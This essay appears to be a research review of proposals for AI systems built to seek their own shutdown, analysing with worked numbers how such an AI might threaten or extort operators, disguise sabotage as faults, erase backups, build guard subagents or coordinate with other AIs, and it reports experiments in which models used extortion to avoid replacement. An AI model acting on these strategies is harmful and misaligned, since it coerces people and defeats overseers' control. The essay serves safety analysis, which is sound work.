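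The commenter compared this to "suicide by cop", in which a person who wants to die threatens police officers so that they will shoot. The risk of being shot would normally deter someone from making such a threat, but here it is the reason for making it. A bluff can be enough, because the officers can't safely wait to find out whether a gun is loaded. An AI could likewise threaten people with a bomb that doesn't exist if they had no time to check. The comparison is less useful for finding a remedy. Police can sometimes keep their distance and talk until the person no longer wants to die, but people can't expect to talk an AI out of its final goal, even if they can keep their distance by disconnecting it.

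### What the draft denied and the published paper grants

Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft played down manipulation on the grounds that, if it succeeded, "the only result would be that the AGI shuts itself down", and people could begin again with another one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for an AI that can plan strategically across many kinds of task.)

This is true of the AI's goal, but the objection was about how the AI would achieve it. A robber who wants only money can still hurt customers.

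In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson accept that a manipulative AI might be as annoying or dangerous as it can to get people to shut it down, and that an AI that learned to hack might use the skill to annoy or scare them. They distinguish the objection that the AI would hurt people from the objection that people would shut it down too often for it to be useful, and note that critics could combine the two into a dilemma. They treat both objections as evidence that unfriendly environments are hard to build rather than as a reason to give up the goal.

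The paper gives the example of an AI that people want to use for cute pictures of animals. It produces disturbing pictures instead, so that they will turn it off. This concedes a point to the critics, but the example is milder than what they had in mind, since people can delete the pictures and suffer no lasting harm. The paper still recommends using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process, on the grounds that they are unlikely to harm humans. But an AI in a laboratory has the same reason to frighten people into shutting it down as one that has been released.

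A reader of *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* raised the same worry in May 2023, asking whether the AI would bully its operators into shutting it down. Zhang, who wrote the post, replied that it could do so only if it was aware of its situation, and that detecting such awareness was one purpose of the scheme. That is a reasonable answer for an AI that doesn't know it has operators, but it helps little with current systems, which often get this information in their instructions. In the Anthropic experiments discussed by LawAI, a legal research institute, models that learned of plans to replace them resorted to extortion, though they did so to stay in use rather than to be shut down.

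### Giving in at once

The commenter who had doubted that a shutdown goal was especially risky also suggested that people commit to shutting the AI down immediately whenever it makes a plausible threat. They would lose the AI's work, but the commenter expected that loss to push people to keep improving alignment.

In the worked example, this policy sets q at 1. The threat is worth 0.99 and the AI never does any work, but it also has no reason to go beyond the threat. The policy is better at preventing violence than it sounds, because the AI will choose whatever gets it switched off soonest, and writing a message is quicker than planting a bomb.

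It would be better still to shut the AI down whenever it asks politely. If a request works as fast as a threat, the AI doesn't need to threaten anyone, and staff don't have to judge whether a threat is plausible. But people would then get no work from the AI, because it works only while they withhold the shutdown it wants. Withholding shutdown also gives it a reason to threaten them.

Conitzer's design tries to avoid this by letting the AI out only when it becomes dangerous. He thinks that if an AI can manipulate people but can't break out of the inner sandbox, the designers have made that sandbox too strong. In the example, an exit that is certain to work after one step is worth 0.99 to the AI, so a threat that takes as long can't be worth more. But making a threat takes little skill. Almost any AI that can write an email can write a threatening one, so an exit that opened before the AI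 could make threats might open on its first day. The designers could instead wait to open the exit until the AI was good at making threats work, but then they would have to judge how frightened their own staff would be.

People also have to keep their commitment to comply. A company that loses a valuable system each time it gives in has a motive to decide that the latest threat isn't plausible. If the AI foresees this, it has a reason to do some damage first to show that its threat is real. The problem is worse when the harm is irreversible, as with a bombing, because complying afterwards can only prevent further damage. A promise to comply prevents the first attack only if the AI knows about the promise, believes it, and makes a demand before it acts.

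### Making shutdown slow

Goldstein and Robinson's main remedy is a slow shutdown. When the AI misbehaves, people reduce its computing power until it is almost off, leaving it too little to manipulate anybody or speed up the shutdown. They keep it like that for a while before turning it off completely. An AI that expects this may decide that it is better off making the animal pictures than misbehaving.

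This is the delay in the worked example, and it is the best of the replies because it lets people stop the harm at once and still deny the AI what it wanted. It also makes their commitment easier to believe. A promise to leave a dangerous machine running at full power would be painful to keep, but a machine that can hardly compute does little harm while they wait.

But the delay has to be slightly longer than the honest task, as the table above shows, so a two-year project needs a slow shutdown of more than two years. By then the staff may want the hardware back, or may find it absurd to keep running a useless system just to teach it a lesson. If the AI expects them to lose patience after a month, only a month of the delay will affect its choice.

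A slow shutdown also has to leave the AI with the right amount of computing power. If the AI's goal is to get its computing use below a threshold, that amount must be too small for the AI to do anything useful for itself but still above the threshold, since below it the AI has already achieved its goal. If the threshold is higher than the amount needed to write a persuasive email, no amount meets both conditions, and people can't disarm the AI without rewarding it.

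The condition that the AI can do nothing during the delay has to cover anything it set going earlier. Schelling's theory is largely about gaining an advantage by giving up your own freedom to act later, and an AI could do this before making its threat. It might start a program on another company's server that deletes a hospital's records, a few each hour, until the AI's own machine stops sending any signals. Reducing the AI's computing power wouldn't stop the program, and might make matters worse, because the AI could no longer call it off. The staff would then have a strong reason to cut the delay short.

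If people use slow shutdown only in response to deliberate threats, the AI has a reason to disguise its sabotage as an ordinary fault. In the example, a convincing fault with a 50 per cent chance of immediate shutdown is worth about 0.50 to the AI, compared with 0.33 for honest work. People could remove this advantage by using slow shutdown for every unplanned stop, including real faults. This might be tolerable, since a faulty system on very little power is usually safe enough, but they would have to follow the rule even when a loose cable had left an expensive machine idle.

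Slow shutdown deters irreversible harm only if the AI needs people to turn it off. An AI could avoid the delay by destroying its own machine along with the building, or by killing the only people able to impose the delay and then pressing the button itself. To prevent this, designers need to keep the means of destruction away from the AI, whatever its goal.

### A happy button and a sad one

In a footnote to the 2023 draft, Goldstein and Robinson suggested another way to make threats unattractive to the AI. The published paper leaves this idea out. The AI would have two shutdown buttons, one for a "happy" shutdown that it wants and one for a "sad" shutdown that it wants to avoid. People would press the happy button after good work, and could threaten a manipulative AI with the sad one. Goldstein and Robinson thought this could limit both disobedience and deliberate harm.

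Suppose a happy shutdown is worth 1 to the AI, a sad one −1, and continuing to run 0. If people respond to a threat by pressing the happy button 30 per cent of the time and the sad button 60 per cent of the time, the threat has an expected value of −0.30, even before counting the honest work the AI gives up. With a single button, the same responses would give the AI a 90 per cent chance of being shut down as it wants. Like the staples AI, an AI with two buttons risks losing what it cares about if it provokes people.

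But the two buttons also give the AI the same reason to resist as the staples AI. If it has misbehaved, or people wrongly suspect that it has, it expects a sad shutdown and would rather keep running. It will try to disable the sad button for the same reason that Russell's coffee machine disables its off switch. This defeats the main reason people want a shutdown-seeking AI, which is that it won't fight them when something has gone wrong.

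The two buttons may even increase the risk of irreversible harm. An AI that has been caught in a lie might think it has an 80 per cent chance of a sad shutdown and a 20 per cent chance of a happy one, which gives it an expected value of −0.6. If it blows itself up, nobody presses either button, and it will prefer this as long as it values that outcome at 0. Designers could try to make destruction count as a sad shutdown too, but they would have to do the same for every other way the AI could put itself beyond their reach.

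The footnote also assumes that the AI will give in to a threat, but according to some theories of rational choice, an agent should become the kind that doesn't give in.

### Treating each attempt as a lesson

Goldstein and Robinson's remaining reply is that people can learn from their failures. After the disturbing pictures, they would adjust the next version of the AI or its environment so that such pictures earn it less than honest work. They expect designers to get better at this as AIs become more capable. They allow that no unfriendly environment may be able to hold a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability.

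How much this helps depends on what the first failures are like. In the discussion under *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, one reader called bullying the operators a relatively benign way to fail. The reader added that people might keep trying until the AI failed in some other way, or that it might fail catastrophically on the first try.

Suppose, for illustration, that each new version has a 2 per cent chance of doing something irreversible before anyone can stop it. If people learn nothing useful from failures, the chance that at least one of 20 versions does so is about 33 per cent. If each failure teaches them enough to halve the risk for the next version, the total stays below 4 per cent however many versions they build. Learning can't reduce the first version's risk, because there is no earlier failure to learn from. Slime Mold Time Mold accepts that a Meeseeks with too hard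 a task might kill the person who set it, in which case a redesign would come too late for that person. It calls this bad for that person but good for everyone else, because the creature won't go on to devour the universe.

Designers may also draw the wrong lesson from small failures. After the disturbing pictures, they know to give pictures a lower reward, but they don't know whether the AI has thought of threatening a user, or would do so once pictures stopped working. If they make each mild form of misbehaviour less rewarding than work, they could leave a more harmful form as the best one remaining. They would do better to make all unplanned shutdowns unrewarding at the same time, and to begin with AIs that have no access to anything they could irreversibly damage.

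Goldstein and Robinson suggest that people could use shutdown-seeking AIs that have already passed safety checks to help design environments for new ones. They might well find threats that people had missed. But each helper wants its own shutdown, not a safe environment for the next AI, so it will look for whatever gets people to accept its work and switch it off. It has a reason to design a good environment only if people can distinguish that from an environment that merely looks good.

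## Preventing restarts, copies and successors

People who give in to an AI's threat and shut it down can switch it on again the next morning, so giving in satisfies an AI that wants one shutdown but not one that wants to stay off permanently. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that an AI that wants permanent shutdown may still have less reason to entrench itself than one that wants a temporary shutdown, which might want to protect itself while it is off. A commenter on their 2023 draft argued instead that the AI might permanently disempower humanity before shutting down, because there would always be a small chance of people reviving it.

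### Pressing now or preparing first

Some invented figures show when each side is right. Suppose the AI can press a working shutdown button now, but there is a 0.3 chance that somebody will later restart it. Permanent shutdown is worth 1 to the AI and anything else is worth 0, so pressing now is worth 0.70. The AI could instead start by erasing its backups or taking away people's power to restart it. With probability s, this works and cuts the chance of a restart to 0.01. Otherwise, people catch the AI.

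- Press now: 0.70
- Prepare, if people simply shut down an AI they catch: s × 0.99 + (1 − s) × 0.70 = 0.70 + 0.29 × s
- Prepare, if people keep a caught AI running for good: s × 0.99

If people simply shut it down, the AI does better by preparing whenever s is above zero, but if they keep it running, only when s is above about 0.71.

Delay can reverse both results. Suppose preparation takes 50 steps and each step multiplies the value of shutdown by 0.99. Even if success is certain, its value is only 0.99 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.60, so the AI presses the button now, whatever people would do if they caught it.

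Goldstein and Robinson think that trying directly to get shut down is more reliable than disempowering people first. For a patient AI in this example, this is true only if people would keep a caught AI running and the plan to disempower them first has less than a 71 per cent chance of success. The second condition gets harder to meet as restarts become more likely.

| Chance of a restart after pressing now | Value of pressing now | Chance of success above which a patient AI prepares, if people keep a caught AI running | Longest preparation worth making at 0.99 a step, if it is certain to succeed |
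|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.95 | 0.96 | 4 steps |
| 30 per cent | 0.70 | 0.71 | 34 steps |
| 60 per cent | 0.40 | 0.40 | 90 steps |
| 90 per cent | 0.10 | 0.10 | 228 steps |

Their view is therefore most convincing for an AI that nobody would want to run again. Owners would want to run a useful AI again, because they have paid for it and have work for it to do. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* even says readers can always turn the AI back on if they think it shouldn't have stopped, though it advises them to think hard first. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, objects that no engineer can guarantee Conitzer's assumption that developers will stop building stronger AI after a shutdown. An AI might reasonably also doubt that developers would leave it off.

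Small risks also add up over time. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a restart each year, the chance of at least one restart within 35 years is about 30 per cent.

Impatience makes these later restarts matter less. Suppose the AI values each step it spends switched off at 1 per cent less than the step before, and any restart would come after 100 steps and last for ever. Such a restart would take away only about 37 per cent of the total value, so pressing now is worth about 0.89 instead of 0.70. The longest preparation worth making falls from 34 steps to 11. An impatient AI also dislikes waiting, which gives it a second reason to press the button now.

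### What to do with an AI caught preparing

A reviewer of Goldstein and Robinson's paper suggested letting an AI shut down immediately if people notice it trying to disempower them. In the restart example, this policy gives the AI reason to prepare however small its chance of success, because it loses nothing if it is caught. The policy can stop an attempt already under way, but it works badly if the AI knows about it in advance. Slow shutdown doesn't deter a patient AI either, because the AI loses nothing by waiting.

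But if an AI wants to be shut down permanently, people can switch it off at once, which ends the immediate danger, and still deny it what it wants by keeping a backup and restarting it later in a sealed environment. This option isn't available with an AI that wants only a single shutdown. If the AI expects a 90 per cent chance of being restarted this way after it is caught, being caught is worth 0.10 to it. With pressing now still worth 0.70, it prepares only if s is above about 0.67. The prospect of a restart therefore deters it almost as strongly as leaving it running for good would, and is much safer.

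People could also make honest behaviour more rewarding for the AI by promising to delete it once it has finished its work. If the promise cuts the chance of a restart to 0.01, preparation can't improve on honest work, even if it is certain to succeed.

Both policies depend on what people do when the AI is off and can't check. A company that promises to delete a valuable system has a strong reason to keep a copy, and the AI can work this out beforehand. The threat of a restart also gives the AI more reason to erase any backups it can reach before anyone catches it.

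Deletion might not satisfy the AI. Goldstein and Robinson want to learn from failures and start again with a new version, which the AI might count as itself.

### What the AI counts as itself

A commenter on the Meeseeks post asked how an AI's wish for shutdown would generalise beyond the cases in training. The AI might want only to stop what is happening to it now. Or it might want never to wake again with the same memories, or care about other instances of itself, or even about other AIs. The commenter thought every version except the first would lead the AI to destroy the world before shutting down.

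| What the AI wants | What would satisfy it | What it might do to make sure |
|---|---|---|
| To stop at this moment | Any immediate halt | Take the quickest way out, whatever it leaves behind |
| To end this run | The end of its current process | Disable anything that restarts the process automatically as part of the same run |
| Never to resume this line of memory | Loss of its saved state | Erase logs and memory files, but leave the trained model alone |
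| To have no copy running | The end of every copy | Search other machines and destroy backups |
| To have no similar system running | The end of altered versions and close relatives too | Attack other developers' systems |
| To have no AI running again | An end to all AI development | Take lasting control of people, or kill them |

The commenter's conclusion is too strong for the cases in the middle of the table. If an AI can wipe the only record of its memories, nobody can restore them, and destroying the world would be a difficult way to get almost the same result. A patient AI may still worry that it missed a copy, but whether it then does something drastic depends on how likely that is to succeed and what happens if it fails.

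The last two goals are much more dangerous, because no single deletion can achieve them. People who know how to build an AI can build another, so the AI has to stop them from using that knowledge. Another commenter on the 2023 draft imagined an AI starting a nuclear war so that nobody would be left to repair it, power it or start it again.

Zhang, who wrote the Meeseeks post, replied that the wish should be very short-sighted. Developers would increase the AI's abilities gradually, so it would become able to shut itself down, and do so, before it had time to extend the wish to anything else. This answer is reasonable if the AI can reach its switch as soon as it becomes capable, but weaker if developers keep it working for months by withholding the switch, since it then has plenty of time to think about restarts.

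In the discussion of the 2023 draft, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, asked what it would mean for AutoGPT to shut "itself" off. AutoGPT is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly calling a language model, and many calls may be running at once.

If shutdown means the end of a forward pass, the computation a language model does to produce one small piece of text, the AI achieves its goal before anything has used the output. If it means that no computer is running the model, the AI might count as shut down while the AutoGPT program is still running and about to call the model again. If it means erasing every copy of the model's weights, the numbers set by training, the AI would have to find every machine that stores them. Gwern also asked what an AI could or should do if its model ran on another company's servers.

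Altered versions of a model make it harder for the model to ensure that it stays shut down. Engineers compress models, average them with other models and train them further for particular uses (fine-tuning). A model might also write a variant of its own source code during a programming task and train the result. Gwern asked whether each of these versions would still be the model "itself" and would still want to shut down.

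Goldstein replied that an AI with at least human-level general intelligence would probably represent itself in some way, and that designers could use this representation to define the goal. He suggested that for agents that store their experiences in a "memory stream", shutdown could mean adding nothing new to the stream. Gwern answered that such an agent could keep the same notes in another file, or continue to act without any new memories, for instance by copying itself onto vulnerable computers.

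Gwern also argued that there was no satisfactory general definition of the self. Under a strict definition, each altered version is a different model because it computes a different function, so an AI that wanted only its own shutdown would let every variant run for ever. A looser definition could count a variant as part of the AI if leaving it running would be bad for people. But an AI that could apply this test accurately would already know what is bad for people, and a shutdown goal was meant to avoid the harder problem of teaching it that.

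Designers can avoid some of this by defining shutdown as the end of a specific process on a specific machine, but then the AI won't care about copies elsewhere. A broader definition covers those copies but gives the AI a reason to find them and shut them down. Under either definition, designers can't rely on the AI to deal with copies harmlessly.

Goldstein and Robinson raise some stranger possibilities. An AI might regard splitting into two as a kind of death, in which case it could achieve its goal by copying itself, which would leave two AIs running instead of one. It might even believe that it ceases to exist whenever it changes, in which case it wouldn't need a shutdown button to achieve its goal.

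They describe an AI that identifies with all its copies or similar versions as particularly dangerous. Suppose it has a 99 per cent chance of deleting any one copy. If there are 200 copies and the chances of failure are independent, it has only about a 13 per cent chance of deleting them all. A method that destroys whole data centres then looks much better to the AI, which has no reason to mind what else it destroys.

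### Agents left behind

An AI that is off can't stop anyone from restarting it, but something it leaves running might. One commenter on the Meeseeks post thought the AI's best strategy would be to create a successor that killed all the humans, and then shut itself down. Another suggested leaving a copy behind for the same purpose. Leaving a copy would suit an AI that cared only about its own run and memories, but not one that counted the copy as itself.

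An AI that wants only to stop at this moment might still build a second AI to end it, which the first critic of the Meeseeks post calls an executioner. The executioner might not share its maker's focus on the present, and nobody knows what it would do afterwards. The same critic thought the AI might rewrite itself into a different agent and count that as its own end, although the new agent would still be running.

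Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, describes the goal a safe AI should have after someone presses its shutdown button. It should suspend itself to disk without building a hidden copy to pursue its earlier goal, and without taking over all the matter in the universe to make sure the original stays off. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* assumes that shutdown would also cover the AI's tools and "children", but sets that part aside, though it is one of the most important details for an AI that wants to be shut down.

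Soares and colleagues separately require that an agent have a reason to create subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands. They doubt that designers can achieve this by penalizing the agent for building others without shutdown buttons, because it would look for something that did the job of a subagent but fell outside the definition. They reject penalties for deception for the same reason. One commenter on the 2023 draft illustrated the danger with an enchanted broom that brings other brooms to life before someone uses its off switch, which stops only the first broom.

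Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that people will shut down only after it has made enough paperclips. It may create subagents to handle parts of the production, not just to shut it down or keep it off, and these could be dangerous if they don't want to be shut down themselves.

They reply that an AI designing a subagent faces much the same problem as people designing an AI. The subagent might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in an undesirable way, so the AI has a reason to make it safe. Since a shutdown goal suits any task, the AI might well give its subagents that goal too.

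Gwern in effect asked why the AI would care. It wants to be off itself, and that goal doesn't require other AIs to want the same. The defenders are right that the AI would care while a rebellious subagent could spoil the paperclips or delay the AI's shutdown. Once the AI is off, the subagent matters to it only if the subagent might restart it, or if the AI counts the subagent as part of itself.

Another commenter described how this could go wrong even when people inspect the work. Suppose people ask the AI to build an assistant for safety research. The AI considers the assistant safe enough if it behaves until people accept it. So the AI keeps the assistant under tight control, which makes it behave well whatever it wants, instead of giving it a safe goal. People test the assistant, find it useful and shut down the AI. The control then ends, and the assistant starts trying to escape.

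The defenders' reply is weakest for guards. A guard that wanted its own shutdown would shut itself down at the first opportunity, so the AI would do better to build one whose goal was to keep a particular system off forever. That open-ended goal would give the guard the usual reasons to resist shutdown, gather resources and copy itself. A shutdown-seeking AI could therefore create the kind of AI that its designers were trying to avoid.

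Gwern pointed out that a model that wants to shut down disappears, whereas an altered version that has lost the wish keeps running and may produce more versions. If an AI creates many variants, the survivors will therefore tend to be those that don't want shutdown, even if nobody intended this.

### Helping other AIs to shut down

An AI could also get help from AIs that it didn't create. Conitzer suggests that an AI might help others to shut down before doing so itself. Whether it would depends on how it makes decisions. An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges an action by what the action would be evidence of. One that follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects. One that follows functional decision theory chooses as if it were settling what every agent that reasons the same way will do.

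Suppose an AI that wants permanent shutdown can press its shutdown button now, an option it values at 0.70. It could instead erase the backups of other AIs like it first, but the delay would lower that value by 0.02. If those AIs erased its backups in return, its chance of staying off would rise by 0.20. Because they reason much as it does, it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will erase its backups if it erases theirs, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't.

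- Help first: 0.70 − 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.84
- Press now: 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.72

An evidential reasoner helps, and a functional reasoner may too if it believes that the other AIs are running the same decision procedure. A causal reasoner assumes that its help doesn't affect what they do, so helping leaves it 0.02 worse off in every case, and it presses now.

This gives an AI a reason to interfere with other people's systems even if it doesn't care whether those systems are off. The reason is stronger if the AI wants its shutdown to be permanent, since other AIs may still be running, and able to erase backups, long after it has stopped.

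Conitzer proposes wording the AI's goal to rule out outside help from other AIs. If other AIs erased its backups, the AI would not have achieved its goal in the required way, so it would have no reason to hope for their help or offer its own. The same wording could discourage it from building another AI to shut it down. But this depends on what the AI considers part of itself. If that includes a fine-tuned version or a subagent, the wording wouldn't rule out help from either. The AI might also try to stop other AIs from helping it, in case their help prevented it from achieving its goal as worded.

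Conitzer accepts that this may sound fanciful and doesn't expect it of today's AIs. He still gives it some weight because people are likely to misjudge how a much more sophisticated AI would think. Backups are a more pressing problem, since an AI can worry about them without any unusual theory of choice.

### A goal limited to this run

The simplest way to stop an AI from preventing restarts is to give it a goal that restarts can't affect. If it wants only its current run to end, pressing a reliable shutdown button gives it nearly the maximum utility, whatever people do afterwards. Erasing backups first wouldn't increase that utility and might delay the shutdown. People could also restart the AI as often as they liked, and each new run would want only to end itself.

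This goal is better than a wish to have been shut down once. One commenter on the 2023 draft noted that an AI with that wish might turn itself on again and then do whatever it liked. After the restart, it would already have achieved its main goal, so that goal would no longer restrain it.

Designers still have to define a run. For a program on one machine, a run can last as long as the process, but for a system that calls a model thousands of times, it might be a single call, a conversation or a project lasting months. If the run is too short, it ends by itself and the goal has no effect. During a long run, the AI may treat an overnight pause as a restart within the same run and try to prevent it.

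The limit also doesn't make the AI careful about what it leaves behind. The AI won't build a system to keep itself off, but it might build one to end the run sooner, or leave useful subagents running because it doesn't mind what they do. It could still threaten people to make them end the run. The limit solves the problem of restarts, but not the other harmful ways the AI might bring about its shutdown.

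### A deadline

Designers could also put a date in the goal. The effect would depend on whether the date is the deadline for the AI to shut down or the end of the period it must stay off.

An AI that wants to be off by midnight has no reason to prevent a restart the next day. But if its work will take until two in the morning, finishing it honestly won't get the AI shut down in time, and threats or sabotage may be the only ways left to meet the deadline. Designers would have to move the deadline whenever the work ran late, and the AI would have to want the new deadline instead of the old one.

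Suppose instead that the AI wants to be off from now until the end of the year. If the chance of a restart is 1 per cent a year, pressing the off button at the start of the year gives it a 99 per cent chance of getting what it wants, so preparing first can add at most 1 percentage point. If people who caught the AI preparing would keep it running past the end of the year, preparing is worthwhile only if it is more than 99 per cent likely to succeed. Wanting to be off for a year is therefore much safer than wanting to be off for ever, but it helps little if the AI is so valuable that the company would restart it within days.

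An AI that isn't sure of the date might suspect that someone has changed its clock, and prepare for a few extra years to be safe. Limiting the goal to the current run avoids this problem, because the AI doesn't need to know the date.

### A ban on remote subagents

In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna model shutdown as a set of safe states that an agent can't leave once it has entered them. Designers can attach conditions to these states. For example, an agent might count as safe only if it shut down within five minutes of starting, or without creating any remote subagents. They warn that subagent creation may be difficult to quantify in practice.

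The model also shows why a shutdown that isn't final needs separate treatment. Gunter and colleagues prove that if every nearly optimal agent soon reaches a safe state in one environment, then agents held to a stricter standard of near-optimality will do so almost as soon in a sufficiently similar one. The proof requires that no unsafe state closely resemble a safe one. Without that condition, the guarantee fails when they replace real shutdown with a state where the agent "plays dead", however small they make the difference between the two. The replacement looks almost the same and earns almost the same reward, but at each step the agent has a tiny chance of leaving it.

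Shutdown may also be temporary for an AI with a backup, although in this case people are the ones who can reverse it. A proof about irreversible shutdown therefore has little bearing on what happens after a restart. The paper also acknowledges that an agent can still do harm before it reaches a safe state.

A ban on remote subagents would rule out the most obvious kind of guard against a restart, but it is hard to decide what counts as a subagent. A copy of the AI on a rented server clearly does. But a short script that deletes a backup every night could also help prevent a restart without being intelligent, and so could a person whom the AI has persuaded to destroy the hard disks. If the ban covers every lasting effect, it becomes another version of the requirement that the AI have little impact on the world, with the same measurement problems.

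If designers make a ban on creating remote subagents part of the AI's goal, an AI that creates one by accident may be unable to achieve that goal until it destroys the subagent, even if people have come to depend on it. Designers could instead block the AI's access to other machines, so that the ban doesn't depend on how the AI interprets it. This would make the AI less useful for work that needs subagents, but if the block failed, the AI would have no new reason to destroy them.

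An AI whose access is blocked could still act through the work it hands over. Conitzer considers keeping an AI sealed off while it runs and reading its answers only after it has shut down. He warns that the answers might be designed to trick people into reactivating it outside the sandbox. An AI that wanted permanent shutdown could instead hand over a program that erased its backups when the staff ran it. An AI that wanted only to end its current run would have no reason to write that program.

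## Whether trained AI systems would pursue shutdown as the arguments assume

The arguments assume an AI that has a settled wish to be shut down and makes plans to fulfil it, such as erasing its backups. Designers can't write such a wish directly into a modern AI. They reward some of its behaviour in training and then have to find out what it has learned. The evidence on what AIs learn this way ranges from theorems about ideal learners to experiments in which language models tried to stay on.

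### Why the sign of a reward matters

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studies AIXI, an idealized mathematical model of a learning agent that no real computer could run exactly. At each step, the agent acts and then receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter define death as the point when percepts stop. The agent can't act after that, because it chooses each action in response to its latest percept.

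In the agent's model of the world, the probabilities of the possible percepts may add up to less than 1. If the model gives one percept a probability of 0.6 after some action and the only other percept 0.3, the missing 0.1 is the agent's probability of dying. The agent values the action by multiplying each reward by its probability and adding the results, so the missing 0.1 contributes nothing. It therefore treats death exactly like a state that gives a reward of zero forever, even if nobody has given it a concept of death.

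Death gives the agent a reward of zero, and whether that is attractive depends on the other rewards it could get. If those lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than death, so the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once. If they are all negative, death is the best outcome, and the agent takes such an action whenever it can. The paper proves both results for an agent that already knows how its world works.

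Shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't normally change what this kind of agent does. If it is choosing between two 10-step plans that earn 0.3 and 0.2 a step, subtracting 1 from every reward changes their totals from 3 and 2 to −7 and −8, so the first plan is still better. But if the agent can also die immediately, that option has no steps to subtract from, so its total stays at 0. The agent would have chosen the first plan over death before the subtraction, but now it prefers to die.

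An engineer who shifts an agent's rewards for some unrelated reason could turn an agent that seeks shutdown into one that resists it. Designers can prevent this by giving the agent an explicit death state and shifting that state's reward along with all the others.

An agent that has to learn about its world only observes histories in which it survived, so it grows more confident that it is safe. AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying falls towards zero along the path it follows, whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

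The paper doesn't apply this to an agent that wants to die, but the consequence is worrying. Suppose such an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that its off switch works one time in ten and that the switch never works. After 20 failed presses, it sees only about an 11 per cent chance that the switch ever works, but it has no new reason to doubt that a bomb it hasn't tried would work. Allowing repeated attempts gives an AI less reason to prepare, but if the switch is unreliable, the AI also learns to look for another method.

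### Agents that ended their episodes early

Real agents are much simpler than AIXI, but some of them have behaved as the theorems would suggest. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), Jena, Agrawal and Sycara trained agents to copy an expert in small grid worlds. In this kind of training, a second program called the discriminator estimates D, the probability that a move came from the expert. Two common rewards are log D, which is never positive, and −log(1 − D), which is never negative.

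In one test the researchers left the discriminator untrained, so that D was always 0.5. Whatever the agent did, it lost about 0.69 at every step under the first reward and gained about 0.69 under the second, so the reward contained no information about the task. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent still did what the designers wanted.

| World | What ends the episode | Success when each step costs 0.69 | Success when each step earns 0.69 |
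|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Reaching the goal | 100 per cent | 0 |
| Locked door | Reaching the goal on the far side | 25 per cent | 0 |
| Four doors | Opening any door, though only the red one counts as success | 38 per cent | 0 |
| Red and blue doors | Opening the blue door, though success requires opening the red one first | 0 | 0 |
| Lava | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 65 per cent | 0 |

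Agents rewarded at each step kept going until time ran out, while those penalised at each step looked for a way to end the episode. With four doors, the penalised agents went to the nearest one. That door was red about a quarter of the time according to the paper's text, although its results table has the 38 per cent given here. Training the discriminator raised success with four doors to 93 per cent, because the penalties then depended on what the agent did.

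The argument that an AI would use drastic means to get shut down assumes that it compares its options only by how likely they are to work and how quickly. These agents chose between doors in that way. Opening the wrong door hurt nobody, but the agents' reward did not depend on whether anyone was hurt.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had already described the problem in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. Early in training, a discriminator can easily distinguish the agent from the expert, so even a reward that can be positive or negative is mostly negative. They say agents commonly end an episode early to avoid further penalties instead of trying to imitate the expert. They also produced the opposite effect in a simulated hopping robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad position. Given a constant positive reward and no expert to copy, the robot learned to stay upright because that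 prolonged the rewards, and it reached about a third of the expert's score.

The proposed remedy, a practical version of the explicit death state, is to have the system learn a reward for the state after the episode ends instead of leaving that reward at zero. Many programs get this detail wrong, according to *DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for learning methods. One test uses a world with three states, where every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A method biased towards early endings does well in the negative version and badly in the positive one.

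An agent can also learn to end its episodes early when continuing would bring more reward. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes exercises for teaching reinforcement learning, raising the reward for falling into a pit to +5 produced an agent that ended up in a pit in all 10 training runs. The best policy was still to head for the goal, which was worth 6.38 from the starting point, while a pit was worth only about 4. But the pit was nearer, and falling into it ended the episode before the agent could discover the goal. Researchers who see an AI switch itself off should likewise check whether shutdown was its best option before concluding that it wanted to be off.

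These agents are also a limited guide to how more capable systems would behave. None of them could threaten anyone. The simulator started a new episode whenever one ended, and the agents could not prevent this, so their behaviour is consistent with wanting to end the current episode but doesn't show whether they would seek permanent shutdown.

### What training for shutdown might teach instead

When designers train an AI with a working shutdown button, pressing the button, shutting down and collecting the reward all happen together. The AI could come to want any of these, and it would behave the same way until something separated them. Training could therefore produce a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one, which is called goal misgeneralization.

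Goldstein and Robinson describe an AI that cares only about its shutdown button, which would have a reason to protect the button from anyone who tried to remove it. They also describe an AI that wants to shut down as often as possible. If staff restarted it every morning, it would get one shutdown a day, while a script that restarted it every minute would give it 1,440. It needs power, working hardware and something to switch it back on, so it would resist deletion for much the same reason that Russell's coffee machine resists its off switch.

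Both AIs would pass Slime Mold Time Mold's test, in which designers give the AI a working switch and see whether it uses it. A better test would include a button that isn't connected to anything, a way to stop without using the button, and a choice between one long shutdown and many short ones. Designers could also train the AI on these cases, but it might still meet a situation that none of them covers.

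Researchers disagree about how a trained AI would behave in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad discusses a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have led to the best behaviour in training. The agent then reaches an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. For every reward function that favours shutting down, there is another with the rewards for those two outcomes swapped, and if the agent is patient enough, this second function favours staying on. At most half of the possible reward functions therefore favour shutdown. With nine such states available, that limit falls to about a tenth.

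This kind of result, usually cited as a warning that AIs will avoid shutdown, could be just as much of a problem for anyone trying to build an AI that seeks it. If the AI learned about shutdown from one kind of switch and then moved to a system with a different kind, the new switch might count as unfamiliar, and we could predict very little from the AI's training about whether it would use that switch.

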